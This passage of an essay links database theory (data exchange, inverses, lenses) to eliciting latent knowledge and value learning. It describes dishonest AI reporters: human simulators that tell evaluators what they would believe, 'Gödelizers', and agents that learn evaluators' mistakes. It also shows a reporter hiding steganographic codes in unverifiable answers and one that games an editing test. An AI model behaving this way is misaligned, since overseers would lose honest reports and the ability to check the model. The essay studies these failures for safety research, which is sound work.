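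The nulls can also be misleading. If someone asks whether Ana and Ben earn different amounts, a program that only compares symbols will find that N₁ differs from N₂ and answer "yes". But both could stand for 40, so "yes" is not certain. Fagin and colleagues found that running a query on a universal solution is unreliable if the query contains even one "not equal". They give another polynomial-time method for queries with at most one "not equal" in each alternative. With two, the problem can be coNP-complete, so a fast general method very probably doesn't exist.

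### Inverses and quasi-inverses

The reverse rule for Works does as well as any reverse rule could, but it is not an inverse. Fagin (*Inverting Schema Mappings*, 2006) requires that a mapping followed by its inverse be an identity mapping. Because the rules permit extra rows, his identity mapping relates each source instance to every instance that contains it.

Pérez (2010), in *The Inverse*, states that a mapping can have an inverse only if it has the unique-solutions property, which means that no two different source instances have the same set of solutions. The employee mapping lacks this property, because raising Ana's salary from 40 to 90 does not change which Works tables are solutions.

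A mapping can have the unique-solutions property and still lack an inverse. Suppose a source has two tables, Day and Night, listing who worked each shift. The rules put day workers in a pay table, night workers in both the pay table and a bonus table, and anyone who worked both shifts in an overtime table as well. Any two different sources then have different sets of solutions. But if Ana is in the pay and bonus tables, she may have worked only days, because no rule forbids paying a day worker a bonus. Arenas, Pérez and Riveros report in *The Recovery of a Schema Mapping* that a mapping built from ordinary dependencies has an inverse exactly when it has the subset property. This means that if every solution for a source I₂ is also a solution for a source I₁, then I₂ contains all the rows of I₁. The example lacks this property because every solution for "Ana worked nights" is also a solution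 for "Ana worked days", but the first source does not contain the second.

Few mappings have inverses, so *Quasi-inverses of schema mappings* (Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues, 2007) relaxes the definition. Two source instances count as equivalent if they have the same solutions, and a quasi-inverse has to recover the source only up to this equivalence. Employee tables with the same names and departments are equivalent even if their salaries differ, and the reverse rule above is a quasi-inverse. Every mapping whose rules each start from a single source row has a quasi-inverse, but a mapping whose rules combine several source rows may not.

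A quasi-inverse can bring back false data. Suppose the company keeps permanent staff and contractors in separate tables, and a mapping copies both into one staff list. Putting everyone on the list back into the permanent table is a quasi-inverse, because mapping the result again produces the same list, even though it records every contractor as a permanent employee. This does no harm if the only questions are about the list, but it misleads anyone who asks about the original tables.

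### Recovering only sound information

Arenas and colleagues call a reverse mapping a recovery if it never excludes the truth, meaning that for every source instance with a solution, the original instance is among the results that mapping there and back allows. A rule that gives everyone a salary of 50 is therefore not a recovery of the employee mapping. A rule that restores the names and leaves both department and salary unknown is a recovery, though it loses departments that could have been restored. A maximum recovery allows only the results that every recovery allows. For the employee mapping, it leaves only the salary unknown. For the staff list, it gives "permanent or contractor" for each person.

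A mapping has a maximum recovery exactly when every source instance that has a solution has a witness solution. A solution J for a source I is a witness solution if every source that has J as a solution also has all the solutions of I. The three-row Works table is a witness solution for the original Employee table, because any source that has it as a solution requires at most those three rows, and every solution for the Employee table contains them. Arenas and colleagues show that universal solutions are witness solutions when the rules are ordinary source-to-target dependencies, so all such mappings have a maximum recovery.

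Some mappings have a maximum recovery but neither an inverse nor a quasi-inverse. Suppose the source lists direct flights, and the target lists the pairs of cities that two flights connect and, separately, the cities where passengers can change. The target does not record which city connects which pair. The maximum recovery puts an unknown city between the two cities in each pair, and gives each city on the second list a flight in and a flight out.

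If the rules leave a choice, there may be no maximum recovery. Suppose payroll clerks file each Sales employee under code A or B, each Legal employee under B or C, and each engineer under C or A. One recovery maps A to Sales, B to Legal and C to Engineering. Another maps A to Engineering, B to Sales and C to Legal. Both count as recoveries because each maps at least one of every department's codes back to that department. But each excludes some errors that the other allows, and no recovery excludes both sets of errors.

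With a maximum recovery, only the first mapping loses information. Mapping from source to target, back to the source, and to the target again allows exactly the same targets as mapping once. For functions, this is the equation r(w(r(s))) = r(s), which the three-bit vault satisfied.

How much a mapping loses also depends on which source instances can occur. Suppose the company copies a second table, Pay(department, salary), alongside Works. In the example data, Sales pays both 40 and 55, so matching the two tables by department would assign both salaries to Ana and both to Ben. If everyone in a department earned the same, matching would restore the Employee table exactly. Arenas and colleagues prove that if a mapping has a maximum recovery and someone learns a constraint on the sources, such as this one, adding the constraint to that recovery gives a maximum recovery for the mapping restricted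 to sources that satisfy it.

They also found that constructing a good reverse mapping can be easier than checking one. For mappings built from ordinary dependencies, their algorithm computes a maximum recovery in exponential time. But no algorithm can correctly decide, for every proposed reverse mapping, whether it is a recovery (the problem is undecidable).

### Information capacity

Richard Hull (1986) compared schemas by how much information they can store. Roughly, one schema has at least the information capacity of another if someone can encode every instance of the second as an instance of the first and decode it without loss. Suppose a company has three named employees, two departments and four salary bands. Each employee has 2 × 4 = 8 possible rows, so there are 8³ = 512 possible Employee tables, but only 2³ = 8 possible Works tables. Every mapping from Employee to Works therefore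 loses information, because an average of 64 Employee tables must share each Works table.

If the department column allowed eight labels instead of two, Works would also have 512 instances. A single label could then store both department and salary band. For example, "label 7" could mean Legal with the highest band. Equal capacity means that a lossless encoding is possible, but not that any particular mapping uses it or that a reader would understand "label 7". *Union and Intersection of Schema Mappings* discusses a way to compare the mappings themselves. A mapping that copies the first two columns of a table transfers more information than one that copies the first and fills the second with unknown values.

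Miller, Ioannidis and Ramakrishnan (1993) classified database translation tasks by what people want to do with the result, and showed that many do not require the two schemas to have equal capacity. Works is enough for someone who only looks up which department people work in. Someone who wants to see all the source data through the target needs a mapping that never gives two sources the same target.

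### Does a view settle a query?

A view is a table that a database computes from other tables, as one could compute Works from Employee. Nash, Segoufin and Vianu studied whether a view settles a particular query. A view V determines a query Q if any two sources with the same view also have the same answer to Q:

if V(s₁) = V(s₂), then Q(s₁) = Q(s₂), for all sources s₁ and s₂.

This is the same as requiring that some function compute the answer from the view alone. The view Works determines "who works in Sales?" but not "who earns more than 50?", because raising Ana's salary to 90 changes the second answer without changing the view.

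A query that the view does not determine can still have certain answers in particular cases. If everyone in Legal earns 55, then Carla, who works there, certainly earns more than 50. The Works view alone doesn't show whether Ana and Ben earn more than 50, so it doesn't determine the query. An overseer could use a reading map in the same way, as long as the map can return "unknown" when the state leaves the answer open.

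Sometimes a view settles a query in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose one view lists all pairs of cities connected by exactly three flights in a row, and another lists those connected by exactly four. These views determine which pairs are connected by exactly five, although no chain of threes and fours adds up to five. City x has a five-flight route to y exactly when there is a city z such that

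- x has a four-flight route to z, and
- every city with a three-flight route to z has a four-flight route to y.

If a five-flight route from x to y exists, its last stop before y can serve as z, since any city that can reach z in three flights can then reach y in four. Conversely, if both conditions hold, the first stop on a four-flight route from x to z can reach z in three flights. By the second condition it can reach y in four, so x can reach y in five. The formula has to use "every", and no conjunctive query over the two views is equivalent to it. Someone who searched only for simple patterns in the views would wrongly conclude that the views lacked the information.

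No general procedure can find all such cases. Nash, Segoufin and Vianu proved that determinacy is undecidable when the views and the query are conjunctive queries joined by "or", and Gogacz and Marcinkowski later proved the same for plain conjunctive queries.

### Changing the source through a view

Suppose someone with access only to Works moves Ben from Sales to Legal and wants the Employee table to change to match. This is the view-update problem. Many Employee tables match the new view but differ in Ben's salary.

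Foster, Pierce and colleagues proposed lenses in 2005 as a way to handle this. A lens is a pair of functions. The function get computes the view from the source, and put takes an edited view together with the old source and returns a new source. A well-behaved lens obeys two laws:

- get(put(v, s)) = v, so the new source has exactly the view that the person asked for.
- put(get(s), s) = s, so if the view has not changed, neither does the source.

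If names identify employees, a simple put moves Ben to Legal and copies his salary of 55 from the old table. A new employee has no salary in that table, so the put needs a default, such as 30.

Some lenses also obey a third law, which requires two edits in a row to have the same effect as the second alone. The employee lens breaks this law. If someone deletes Ben from Works and later adds him back, his salary becomes 30, because the deletion removed the 55 from the table. Applying only the final view to the original table would have kept his salary at 55.

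Unlike a writing map, put also takes the old source as input. In the three-bit vault, any writing map had to fill in the camera bit c and the wiring bit k arbitrarily. The function put(y, (d, c, k)) = (y, c, k) keeps both and changes only whether the diamond is inside. So an overseer can make changes in human terms without a two-way translation if the original state is still available and the details outside the description should stay the same.

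The laws don't determine what an edit should leave unchanged. In 1981, Bancilhon and Spyratos suggested that the designer choose a second view, called a complement, and hold it constant during the edit. Together, the two views determine the source. One complement of Works lists each person's salary, so Ben keeps his 55. Another lists how far each salary is above or below the department's standard rate. If that rate is 50 in Sales and 60 in Legal, Ben was 5 above it, and after the move he earns 65. Both versions give the requested view, so nobody could tell them apart by checking Works. Someone who writes an edited description into a network's activations has to make the same kind of choice about everything the description leaves out.

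### The model's state as a source

These ideas can be applied to a network by treating the model's state as the source instance, the human description as the target, and the reading map as the mapping between them. Determinacy carries over exactly, because its definition mentions only functions and works for any set of states. A correct reading map for a concept exists if and only if the state determines the concept. Similarly, an overseer who has only the description can work out the answer to a further question only if the description determines that answer. The lens laws carry over for the same reason. But the theorems about universal solutions and maximum recoveries depend on rules of a particular logical form, and nobody has shown that useful reading maps have that form.

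Database theory also suggests what to do when developers replace a model. Arenas and colleagues consider a company that has one mapping from its old source to a target and another from its old source to a new source. For ordinary dependencies, the best way to get from the new source to the target is to translate the data back into the old schema with a maximum recovery, then apply the old mapping. A developer with a reading map for an old network could try the same method on a new network, but it would miss any concept that only the new network represents.

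The analogy fails because database theory takes the schemas and the rules as given. In Fagin and colleagues' definition of data exchange, the only input is a source instance. Their work grew out of Clio, a tool that generates rules from a list of correspondences between two schemas. People can draw up such a list for a database because its columns have names and someone usually remembers what they are for. A network's activations have no column names, so the overseer has to infer both the schema and the mapping. If the inferred mapping is wrong, the theorems still hold, but the certain answers are certain only relative to that mapping.

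One could extend the idea of certain answers to cover this uncertainty by accepting an answer only if every mapping that fits the evidence gives it. In the three-bit vault, 16 functions fit the labels. For each of the four states where the camera misleads, eight of these functions give "inside" and eight give "not inside". The overseer would therefore have no certain answers about any of those states without a further assumption that rules out some of these functions.

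## Which direction does eliciting latent knowledge need?

To find out whether the diamond is still in the vault, an overseer needs only a one-way translation from the predictor's internal state into human terms. The right translation is hard to find because wrong ones can match every answer people can check. Some proposals for ruling out the wrong translations make the predictor do part of its work in human concepts, which requires much more than a one-way translation.

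### What the reporter has to do

Christiano and colleagues divide the predictor into a part that works out what is going on and a part that turns the result into video. They attach a reporter, which takes the first part's results and a question, and outputs an answer. The simplest way to train the reporter is on scenarios that people fully understand, such as ones where a weak AI operates the vault and tampers with the camera only in obvious ways. The hope is that a reporter that answers these easy questions correctly will also answer honestly when people can't tell what happened.

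To work out what a good reporter would do, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others. The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and the proposed actions, then calculates the probabilities of everything else. Real neural networks are much messier, but the researchers want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so a failure in this simple case is enough to reject a method.

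In this setting, the direct translator calculates each human node from some of the predictor's nodes, then answers from the human nodes as a person would. This requires translating only from the predictor's concepts to human ones. An overseer who asks whether the diamond is inside and is told "no" can reject the plan without learning how the theft works.

The formal statement of the problem requires only that the model do its original task about as well as before, in about the same time, and not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but they list signs of it. One is that some feature of the computation tracks the fact, and this tracking improves the model's predictions. This excludes facts that the model's state determines only by accident, such as whether a prompt has an odd number of letters.

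A direct translator exists only if the human nodes are functions of the predictor's nodes. *ELK Thought Dump* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) raises a doubt about whether one exists. If the truth of a belief is just its predictive accuracy, each agent has a private language for its own observations, and because different agents have different sensors, it isn't clear what translating between those languages would mean. The vault is an easier case than most because the human already has a rough idea of how the diamond affects the camera image.

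### Which questions the report covers

Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation. A question must already mean something to the person asking it, and the right answer must be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. They leave out borderline cases and new concepts, and accept that important events may take place that people have no way of asking about. They test these limits on some odd cases:

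- **A chair.** An AI that represents the world as constantly changing fields has to say whether this is the chair someone sat on a minute ago. If nobody has touched it, the answer is "yes". If someone has swapped it for a lookalike, it is plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened. If they replaced it piece by piece, like the ship of Theseus, people can argue about whether it is the same chair, but the explanation that nothing has happened is still wrong.
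- **Miasma.** The overseers think that bad air causes flu, and the AI represents viruses. It doesn't have to explain viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, it should ideally report miasma, because something real lies behind the pattern that people use the word for. If a poisoner worked through the guest list, it should not. But Christiano and colleagues would not treat a mistake here as a failure, because the human theory is too thin for definite answers.
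- **A strawberry.** If an AI assembles a strawberry from atoms, it is unclear whether the result counts as one. Whether someone picked it from a plant is a much clearer question.
- **Machines in the brain.** Bob picks 7 as a random number because of tiny machines in his neurons. "Chance" is an acceptable explanation, since the person asking had no better one to begin with. If a machine makes Bob answer "Paris" when Alice asks for the capital of France, it is wrong to say that he learned it at school.

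In each case, the reading map has to separate the ordinary explanation of what people see from every other explanation. It can group the others as "something else happened", which is easier than describing them.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance narrow elicitation is enough for deploying powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and leave their options open, people can put off the harder questions until they are wiser. The weak point of narrow elicitation is manipulation that nobody would recognise. Suppose a brilliant marketer designs a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. In the viewer's own terms, nothing distinguishes this advertisement from any other, so no answer to a narrow question would reveal the problem. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking what the viewer would have come to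 value after seeing each of many other advertisements. In almost all of those futures the viewer doesn't care about paperclips, which suggests that something unusual happened in this one. They call this approach their current best guess and say it needs much more work.

### Two reporters that fit every label

The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and fills in the human nodes with what a person would believe after seeing them. The direct translator fills them in with what the person should believe. Both fit labels that contain no mistakes, but the simulator fits better when the labels contain mistakes. Suppose the camera misleads in 1% of the training cases for the three-bit vault, and the person writing the labels trusts the camera. Reading c then matches every label, while reading d matches only 99%.

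Better labels help only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider having the vault's operator write the labels, since they know about their own tampering. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator uses number 9, while an onlooker checks only 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this onlooker gets the case wrong. One that simulates a very patient onlooker, who checks all hundred, gets it right but still misses an attack that depends on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but if training the predictor is a more efficient way to gain knowledge than anything people and their assistants can do, some of the predictor's knowledge will still be missing from the labels.

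### Interpretations that make any answers true

*For ELK truth is mostly a distraction*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that developers could get the wrong translation even if they could guarantee that the reporter translates from the predictor's state and never simulates a person. It treats the problem as one in model theory, the branch of logic that studies which structures make which sentences true. The human's answers are the sentences, and the parts of the network are the objects that the sentences could be about. Training searches for an interpretation, an assignment of words to objects and relations, that makes the answers true. This doesn't guarantee that "diamond" will refer to the predictor's representation of diamonds. If the predictor's representation of eggs fits the answers better, training will match the word to that instead.

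Such an interpretation is easy to build. Suppose a person answers that the diamond is on the pedestal and that the robber is not. Let "the diamond", "the pedestal" and "the robber" refer to units 17, 42 and 99 of the network, and let "is on" hold between unit 17 and unit 42 but no other pair. Both answers are now true, whatever those units do. The method works for any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", because Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that some structure makes them all true. If the network has at least as many parts as that structure has objects, we can match each object with its own part and copy the relations across.

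A reporter could even choose a new interpretation for every question, by working out what the person would say and then finding an interpretation that makes it true. The post calls these reporters "Gödelizers". They are honest translators in the sense that their answers are true under their own interpretations, but they are no more useful than human simulators. Adding questions whose answers follow logically from earlier ones doesn't help either, because an interpretation that makes a set of sentences true also makes everything they entail true.

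As noted in the post, more data would still remove many accidental interpretations, since few things in the physical world have exactly the same structure. A Gödelizer also needs to work out what the person would say, or find a shortcut, so anything that makes the human simulator hard to compute might make the Gödelizer hard to compute too. The argument is strongest against treating true answers as evidence of a correct translation when any translation is allowed. Sutter and colleagues' result about causal abstraction is similar: any network can pass the test for any algorithm if arbitrary maps are allowed.

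Barbiero and colleagues give an example of a translation that swaps two concepts. A network that classifies digits as even or odd has two internal concepts with Latin labels, *nulla* (none) and *unum* (one). For a picture of a zero, *unum* is on and *nulla* is off. Translating *unum* as "zero" and *nulla* as "one" passes their test of interpretability because the network's answer and the person's agree, even though it gives each Latin word the other's dictionary meaning.

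Two opposite translations can also pass the same test. Suppose a network takes two digits, each a zero or a one, and outputs whether their sum is even. The sum is even exactly when the digits match, so someone who reads every zero as a one and every one as a zero will still predict the output correctly for all four possible inputs. Asking whether the sum is zero would expose the mistake.

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that choosing between such translations requires additional information, for example from a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's activations. This works for digits because people can recognise a zero, but in the vault nobody can label the cases that would distinguish between the translations.

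The Forum post suggests using the network's structure as the extra evidence, by training the reporter on the conclusions of experts who take networks apart to see how they work. The experts would also follow each concept from when it first appears during training, since what a name refers to often depends on how people first introduced it. The reporter would copy any systematic errors the experts make, and the post concedes that the experts' methods still need much improvement.

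### An impossibility theorem for training on behaviour

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the problem of the human simulator into a theorem. They describe the environment with a causal influence diagram, which shows how variables, the agent's decisions and its reward depend on each other. The developers can base the reward only on variables that they observe. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable, Y, that the question asks about. An answer y is honest if the agent's own model makes y at least as probable as any other value y′:

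Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the agent observes).

A robustly capable agent maximizes its expected reward under any change to the environment. For example, if a weather agent learns that its wind gauge is stuck at "no wind", it uses its other measurements instead. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, an agent that is capable enough and has enough information to work out Y is honest exactly when it is truthful. This gives some reason to hope that rewarding true answers would produce honesty.

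They prove two results against this hope, both about an "evaluation simulator", an agent that gives the answer its evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn the pattern behind them, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. The vault with 1% of its labels wrong is a small example. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may produce either an honest agent or an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training method that doesn't favor one agent over another when both are robustly capable in the training situations.

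The second result holds because "give the true answer" and "give the answer the evaluator would accept" require the same behaviour in every training situation. Agents with either goal therefore score perfectly, and an indifferent method does not favour either. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to spot faulty code from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are right, the agent may approve code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

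The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that such a method *may* produce a dishonest agent, and gives no estimate of how often this would happen. Real training methods such as gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps, find some solutions more readily than others, though nobody has shown that gradient descent favours honest ones. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine the network's internal computation, since they use more than behaviour.

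Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the environment, that each question unambiguously names one of them, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. They set aside ontology mismatch, in which the agent and its developers describe the world with different variables. Translation is therefore trivial in their setting, because "the diamond is inside" is already a variable in the agent's model, and the theorem shows that elicitation can fail even when both sides share every concept. On ontology mismatch, they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model. No reading map exists for such a concept, and training the reporter better would not create one.

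### Ways to prefer the direct translator

Christiano and colleagues had already tried to steer training away from human simulators by penalising features they expected such a simulator to have. Each penalty helps in some cases, but for each they also describe a case where it fails or might fail.

One idea is to penalise complexity, because the simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms. But those definitions can be long. Christiano and colleagues give an example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, while the humans see only the total number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects that move and collide. The direct translator has to specify the pattern of cells for each kind of object,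 so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator needs the rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects are big enough, simulating a human is simpler than translating.

Another idea is to penalise reporters that use results from late in the predictor's computation. The simulator needs the final video, which the predictor computes last, after it has computed the theft. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor's results settle what people will believe but not yet whether the theft will happen. A reporter penalised for using later results would then answer that the diamond is safe.

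Checking answers across many situations seems more promising. Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber, and some harmless-looking action gives a 49% chance of tampering. Humans don't understand the action and think this chance is only 1%. The diamond will look safe in about half of these cases. People would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, so the human simulator reports each in about 25% of cases. It reports both together in fewer than 1%, although independent events with those frequencies would coincide in about 6%. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, with no correlation. An overseer could therefore use the strange correlation to detect the simulator.

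A reporter could learn to adjust its answers until the correlation disappeared. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a strategy like this always exists, but they think it quite possible that, for some check, answering honestly would take much less computation than cheating.

### Making the predictor work through human concepts

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Several groups of proposals use the reporter's answers for something besides informing people.

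The largest group of prizewinners would reward the reporter if its answers are useful to another AI. In the most common version, a second model guesses the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. This is a round trip that starts from the predictor's state s. The reporter acts as the reading map r, the second model is the writing map w, and the reward depends on how close w(r(s)) is to s.

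In the three-bit vault, suppose people ask whether the diamond is inside and whether the camera shows it. The direct translator answers with d and c, so the second model can restore two of the three bits. The human simulator answers both questions with c, so it passes on only one bit and gets less reward.

The simulator can let the second model restore more of the state by hiding messages in its answers, which is known as steganography. The Alignment Research Center notes that a reporter can vary its wording without changing the meaning, or give arbitrary answers where people have no idea of the truth. Suppose people also ask two questions about the far side of the Moon whose answers they can't check. The simulator can answer c to both questions about the vault, then use its answers about the Moon to pass on d and k. The second model now restores all three bits, so w(r(s)) = s for every state.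 The direct translator can't match this, because its true answers about the Moon carry no information about k. But the simulator is still wrong about the diamond whenever the camera misleads, so a lossless round trip doesn't show that the answers mean what people take them to mean.

Entrants proposed standardising the wording and checking that answers are consistent. Organisers could also leave out questions unrelated to the vault. But whenever tampering is possible, the observations leave many details unsettled, and a reporter could use its answers about them as a code. The organisers regarded this as a further pessimistic assumption about the world, and awarded prizes to proposals that failed only under it.

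A different group of proposals would have the predictor hand over some of its reasoning:

1. The predictor works for a while and reaches a state S.
2. The reporter translates S into a state S′ of the human's model.
3. Another AI continues the reasoning from S′ as a human would, or better.
4. The reporter translates the result back, and the predictor combines it with S and carries on.

This needs both a reading map and a map back into the predictor's terms. A human simulator would gain nothing from the exchange, because it would already have had to do all the human reasoning itself. Honest translation might save some work, but the Alignment Research Center describes a way to save more. The reporter could describe an imaginary room where a computer in the corner is running a calculation the predictor needs, and make the computer's output crucial to what happens next. The other AI would then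 do the calculation and send back a useful result, even though S′ had almost nothing to do with the vault.

A third proposal tests the reporter by editing the predictor. Someone chooses a different answer to one question, and an algorithm looks for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer. The predictor then recalculates everything that depends on the change, and people judge whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible. This resembles the put function of a lens, which changes what the description mentions and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. A bad reporter can pass this test by checking one fixed spot in the network. If the spot is unchanged, the reporter simulates a human answering as usual. If the spot has been edited, the reporter decodes the edit as the chosen answer and simulates a human who supposes that answer is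 true. The algorithm will choose to edit this spot because that takes a smaller change than moving the diamond in the predictor's representation.

All these proposals would be harder to cheat if the system had to predict the video from human concepts alone, but then it would predict worse. If the next frame depends on the wiring bit k, a system that uses only whether the diamond is inside and whether the camera shows it can only guess k, and loses a full bit of information. Barbiero and colleagues describe this as a general limit on models whose concepts carry less information about a task than the inputs do. Predicting worse also conflicts with the requirement that the predictor do its original task about as well as before.

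One workaround in their paper lets the rule that turns concepts into outputs vary with the input, so information can bypass the concepts. People then don't know in advance which rule the model will use on new data, so they can't easily verify what it will do. Limiting the model to a fixed set of rules makes each rule checkable, although the choice among them still depends on the input. The proposal in which the predictor hands over reasoning has a similar bypass, since the predictor keeps S. Keeping S protects the predictor's accuracy but weakens the pressure on the translation to carry everything. So developers who want the round trip to enforce a good translation must choose between leaving room for hidden codes and losing accuracy on whatever human concepts don't capture.

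### Beliefs, information and knowledge

Even the correct one-way translation can leave out something that matters. *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction* separates three goals that people might have in mind when they talk about eliciting latent knowledge:

- Eliciting latent beliefs means getting answers that match what the predictor represents as true. The answers may be false if the predictor is wrong, and they cover only what people already have the words to ask.
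- Eliciting latent information means getting everything the predictor represents, in full detail, or at least a warning when an answer omits something.
- Eliciting latent knowledge, strictly speaking, means getting all of this with a guarantee that it is true.

A one-way translation is enough to elicit a model's beliefs. To elicit its information, the overseer needs either a two-way translation or a one-way translation with a reliable sign of what was lost.

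The post illustrates the gap between beliefs and information with jade, an example Kim had used to argue about the sciences of the mind. In 1763, a century before anyone distinguished jadeite from nephrite, the vault holds a lump of jadeite. People really need jadeite, though nobody knows it yet. One plan would chemically turn the jadeite into nephrite, and the predictor represents the change. The overseers ask whether the lump of jade is still in the vault, and the reporter answers "yes".

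The answer is correct, and nobody in 1763 would find the question ambiguous. The reading map translates both minerals as "jade", which loses the difference between them, and checking the reporter's honesty would not recover it.

If the reporter answers in an improved version of human language, that could make matters worse. In another of the post's examples, people can't tell moonshine from water, and call their bottle of moonshine a "bottle of water". A robber swaps it for real water. A reporter that has refined the concept of water answers that there is a bottle of water in the vault. That is true in the reporter's refined English, but the people who asked will misunderstand it.

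No translation can guarantee truth. If the predictor's diamond bit is wrong in 1% of cases, even a lossless translation will pass on the errors. The post argues that asking for truth as well as the AI's beliefs amounts to automating science, and that people need only the beliefs to know whether an AI is trying to do what they want. Christiano and colleagues don't require the predictor to be right either. They require only that the reporter not give an answer the model knows to be worse than another.

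The larger disagreement is over how many of an AI's beliefs overseers need to understand. According to the post, they can't be sure of its aims until all of its beliefs are transparent. Christiano and colleagues would accept the answer about the jade, since narrow elicitation leaves out concepts that people don't have yet, and they expect wiser people to deal with such matters later. That seems reasonable if the plan affects one lump, because people who learn about the two minerals in 1863 can look for more jadeite. But if the plan would convert all the jadeite on Earth, they will learn the difference too late, even though every answer they received was correct.

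## Which direction does oversight through human judgement need?

An overseer who learns that the diamond will still be in the vault also has to judge how good that outcome is compared with the alternatives. People make such judgements in human concepts, while the predictor represents a plan's consequences in its own. A one-way translation, from the predictor's concepts to human ones, is enough to connect the two. If the reading map r turns each model state into a human description, and U gives each description a value, the score of a state s is U(r(s)). Calculating this score doesn't require turning a human description into a model state.

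Getting U is harder. Few people could write down everything they value, so developers usually try to learn U from feedback. But the people who give the feedback don't see the whole state and may have false beliefs about it.

### Values about things nobody observes

In the essay *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that human values take latent variables in people's own world-models as their inputs. Someone who wants strangers to be happy wants them to actually be happy, not just look happy. But happiness is also not a term in fundamental physics, and people cared about it long before anyone knew about quantum fields.

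Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from possible worlds and asks the person to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide takes place in a distant country but doesn't appear in the pictures, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. In another, mass graves appear in a news photograph, and the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that the person objects only to genocides that reach the news.

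If people ranked the AI's actions instead of the pictures, they would need to predict what each action leads to. Some actions might not fit their model of the world at all, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted a premodern one. Watching what people choose wouldn't show everything they value either, because they may value the happiness of strangers, most of whom their choices never affect.

The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in an AI's model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means here. This amounts to asking what the reading map should be. For some concepts there may be no answer. Suppose a person values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI adopts the person's model, it will predict the world badly. If it keeps its own model, nothing in that model corresponds to the happiness of ghosts. An overseer could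 learn from a reading map that there are no ghosts, but someone would still have to decide how much the person's wish should now count, which depends on what the person would want after finding out.

### Carrying a utility function into a new ontology

An AI faces a similar problem when it replaces its own ontology. Suppose its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms, and it then adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an early paper on such cases, uses a map φ from the new ontology to the old one and gives each new state s the utility U(φ(s)), where U is the original utility function. If the old ontology is a person's and the new one is an AI's, φ is a reading map. When φ is uncertain, it gives each old state a probability, and the utility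 of s is the average of U weighted by those probabilities.

Choosing φ takes a second map, from old states to new ones, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ even though it may not be a true inverse. A search adjusts both maps until each ontology simulates the other as well as possible:

1. Translate a new state into the old ontology, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. It should match the prediction that the new ontology makes directly.
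2. Do the same starting from an old state.
3. Check that the two ontologies also predict similar sensor readings.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one, then discovers there are five. The search finds a φ that maps the new end squares to the old end squares, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It maps the new middle square to either of the old middle squares, with a probability of about one half each. The new utility is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, which seems right. If the agent had instead valued the old third square at 10 and the others at 0, the new middle square would be worth about 5.

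De Blanc observes that both round trips come close to recovering the original state, but this overstates the accuracy of one of them. Starting from the old ontology, which has four squares, each middle square comes back as itself about 85% of the time. Starting from the new one, which has five, the middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time and otherwise becomes a neighbour, because five squares can't all stay distinct when translated into four. This doesn't affect the utility function, because calculating it never uses φ⁻¹.

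So the method needs maps in both directions to find the translation, but only one to apply it. It also needs no human labels, because it estimates φ from how states change when the agent acts. But the method is far from practical for translating between a person and a neural network. It assumes that both ontologies have the same actions and sensors, and de Blanc describes it as ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies. Even in the corridor, the search found several solutions that no small change would improve, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs.

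### Learning values from an evaluator with false beliefs

Lang and Forré study how to learn U when the evaluator may misunderstand what the AI did. Their model keeps what happened separate from what the evaluator believes happened:

- The human ontology assigns a list of feature strengths to each course of events. Stacking these lists as rows gives a matrix Λ.
- The evaluator sees only an observation, such as a video or a test report, and forms beliefs about how strong each feature is. Stacking these feature beliefs gives a matrix E, with one row for each observation.
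- The evaluator's values are a list of weights R, one for each feature. The true values of the courses of events are ΛR, while the scores that the evaluator gives to the observations are ER.

The learner has Λ, E and the scores, and must infer ΛR from them. It can't treat a score as the value of what happened, because the evaluator scored what they believed had happened.

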